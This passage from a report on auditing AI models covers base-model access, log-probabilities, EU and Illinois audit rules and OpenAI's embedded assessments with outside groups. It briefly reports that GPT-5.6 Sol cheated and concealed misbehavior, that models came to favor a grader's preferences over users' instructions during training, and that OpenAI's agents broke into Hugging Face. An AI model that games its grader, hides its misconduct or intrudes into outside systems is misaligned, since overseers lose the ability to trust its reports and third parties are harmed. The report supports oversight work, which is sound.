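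The excess may also come from a new base model in the later version rather than from post-training. If the developer confirms that both versions share a base, any change between them must come from later training or from the software and instructions around the model. The auditor then needs the open families only to judge whether the change was unusual. Either way, the method gives no information about hedging already present in the earlier version.

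### Access that would replace the estimate

The most informative replacement would be log-probabilities from the closed model's base and chat checkpoints on text the auditor chooses. With these, the auditor could calculate the real shift, look for unexpected changes with Diff Mining and estimate the rates of rare failures.

Supervised queries to the base model would be enough for the hedging audit. The auditor would send the 600 questions in a format that suits a base model and score the replies. If the base model hedged in 50 percent of them, the estimated hedging rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, making it much more precise than the range of 18 to 71 percent.

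The developer could also run the questions itself and return only the results. This discloses the least, but the auditor has to trust that the developer used the right checkpoint and scored the answers fairly. The results would be more credible if the auditor watched part of the run or rescored a random sample of answers.

More queries to the chat model can't substitute for any of these. Goyal, Cen and Ho studied such trade-offs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by training small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied the number of queries, the size of the networks and how much access the auditor had to the model. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring how unequally simple classifiers treated two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped one response for another. In lie detection,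 only the first layer of internal access was crucial, and further access sometimes made no difference or worsened results on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

The levels of access in these experiments all concern a single finished model, so the experiments don't measure how much it would help to see an earlier one. The trade-off doesn't seem to hold for questions about origins, because more answers from the assistant wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about its base model's rate.

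### What the law provides

In the EU, developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access, including logits, internal activations and written reasoning "as appropriate". Teams should also get relevant training data and the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

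The code doesn't mention the base model. A helpful-only model has already been trained to follow instructions, so comparing it with the released assistant would at best isolate the later safety training. The code also limits who gets access and why. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluations concern large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation, so an audit of hedging about tax policy would probably not qualify.

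Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor's task, however, is to check whether the developer complies with the Act, which chiefly requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act grants the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for that task, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor might argue that this covers a base model if the developer's safety plan relies on comparisons with one, but the Act doesn't mention any right to query it.

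### What recent evaluations provided

Developers have given some evaluators more than the finished model. For its tests of GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early checkpoints. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on incidents OpenAI had shared to report that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehavior. Those incidents show how the model behaved inside the company, but not which stage of training caused that behavior.

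*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes checkpoints as a way to examine how behavior changes over training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found models increasingly favoring a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. An outsider with only the released model and a surrogate pair could not have established this.

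An auditor's access can also be very narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests after post-training. This review is close to the option in which the developer computes the results and an outsider checks them.

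Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' control. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI as promising "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" and records of training interventions. By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization, and talks were continuing. The "selected" checkpoints may not include the base model, so an auditor should ask for it explicitly.

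### Secrecy and security

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although leaders of both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

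It is reasonable to worry about disclosing log-probabilities from both checkpoints. Diff Mining can recover the subjects of a model's training from them, so the same data that would let an auditor explain a bias could show a competitor part of the training recipe. One of Reuters' sources similarly said that risk evidence in general can overlap with what developers regard as crucial intellectual property, which can lead to arguments over redactions.

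Much of this conflict disappears if the auditor asks only for what the claim requires. A competitor would learn almost nothing from a single hedging rate for the base model. For more sensitive work, Apollo Research proposes isolated evaluation environments, and the Illinois law lets developers insist on review at their own premises and restrict note-taking. Under the EU code, evaluators must agree to keep commercial information confidential, and developers may not store or analyze the evaluators' test data without permission.

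Base models also raise a security problem, because they lack the training that makes an assistant refuse dangerous requests. A developer could reasonably screen an auditor's prompts before running them, but it can also use that screening to block embarrassing ones. The auditor therefore needs the right to disclose which tests the developer refused. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right with OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

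Reversing a model's alignment can also be misused to obtain harmful output. For a harmless trait such as hedging, an auditor can safely publish the questions, scores and calculations so others can check them. For dangerous behavior, the auditor should publish the measured rate, its uncertainty and the assumptions behind it, and give the harmful outputs and working details only to the developer or a responsible authority. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors similarly include a disclosure period before publication.
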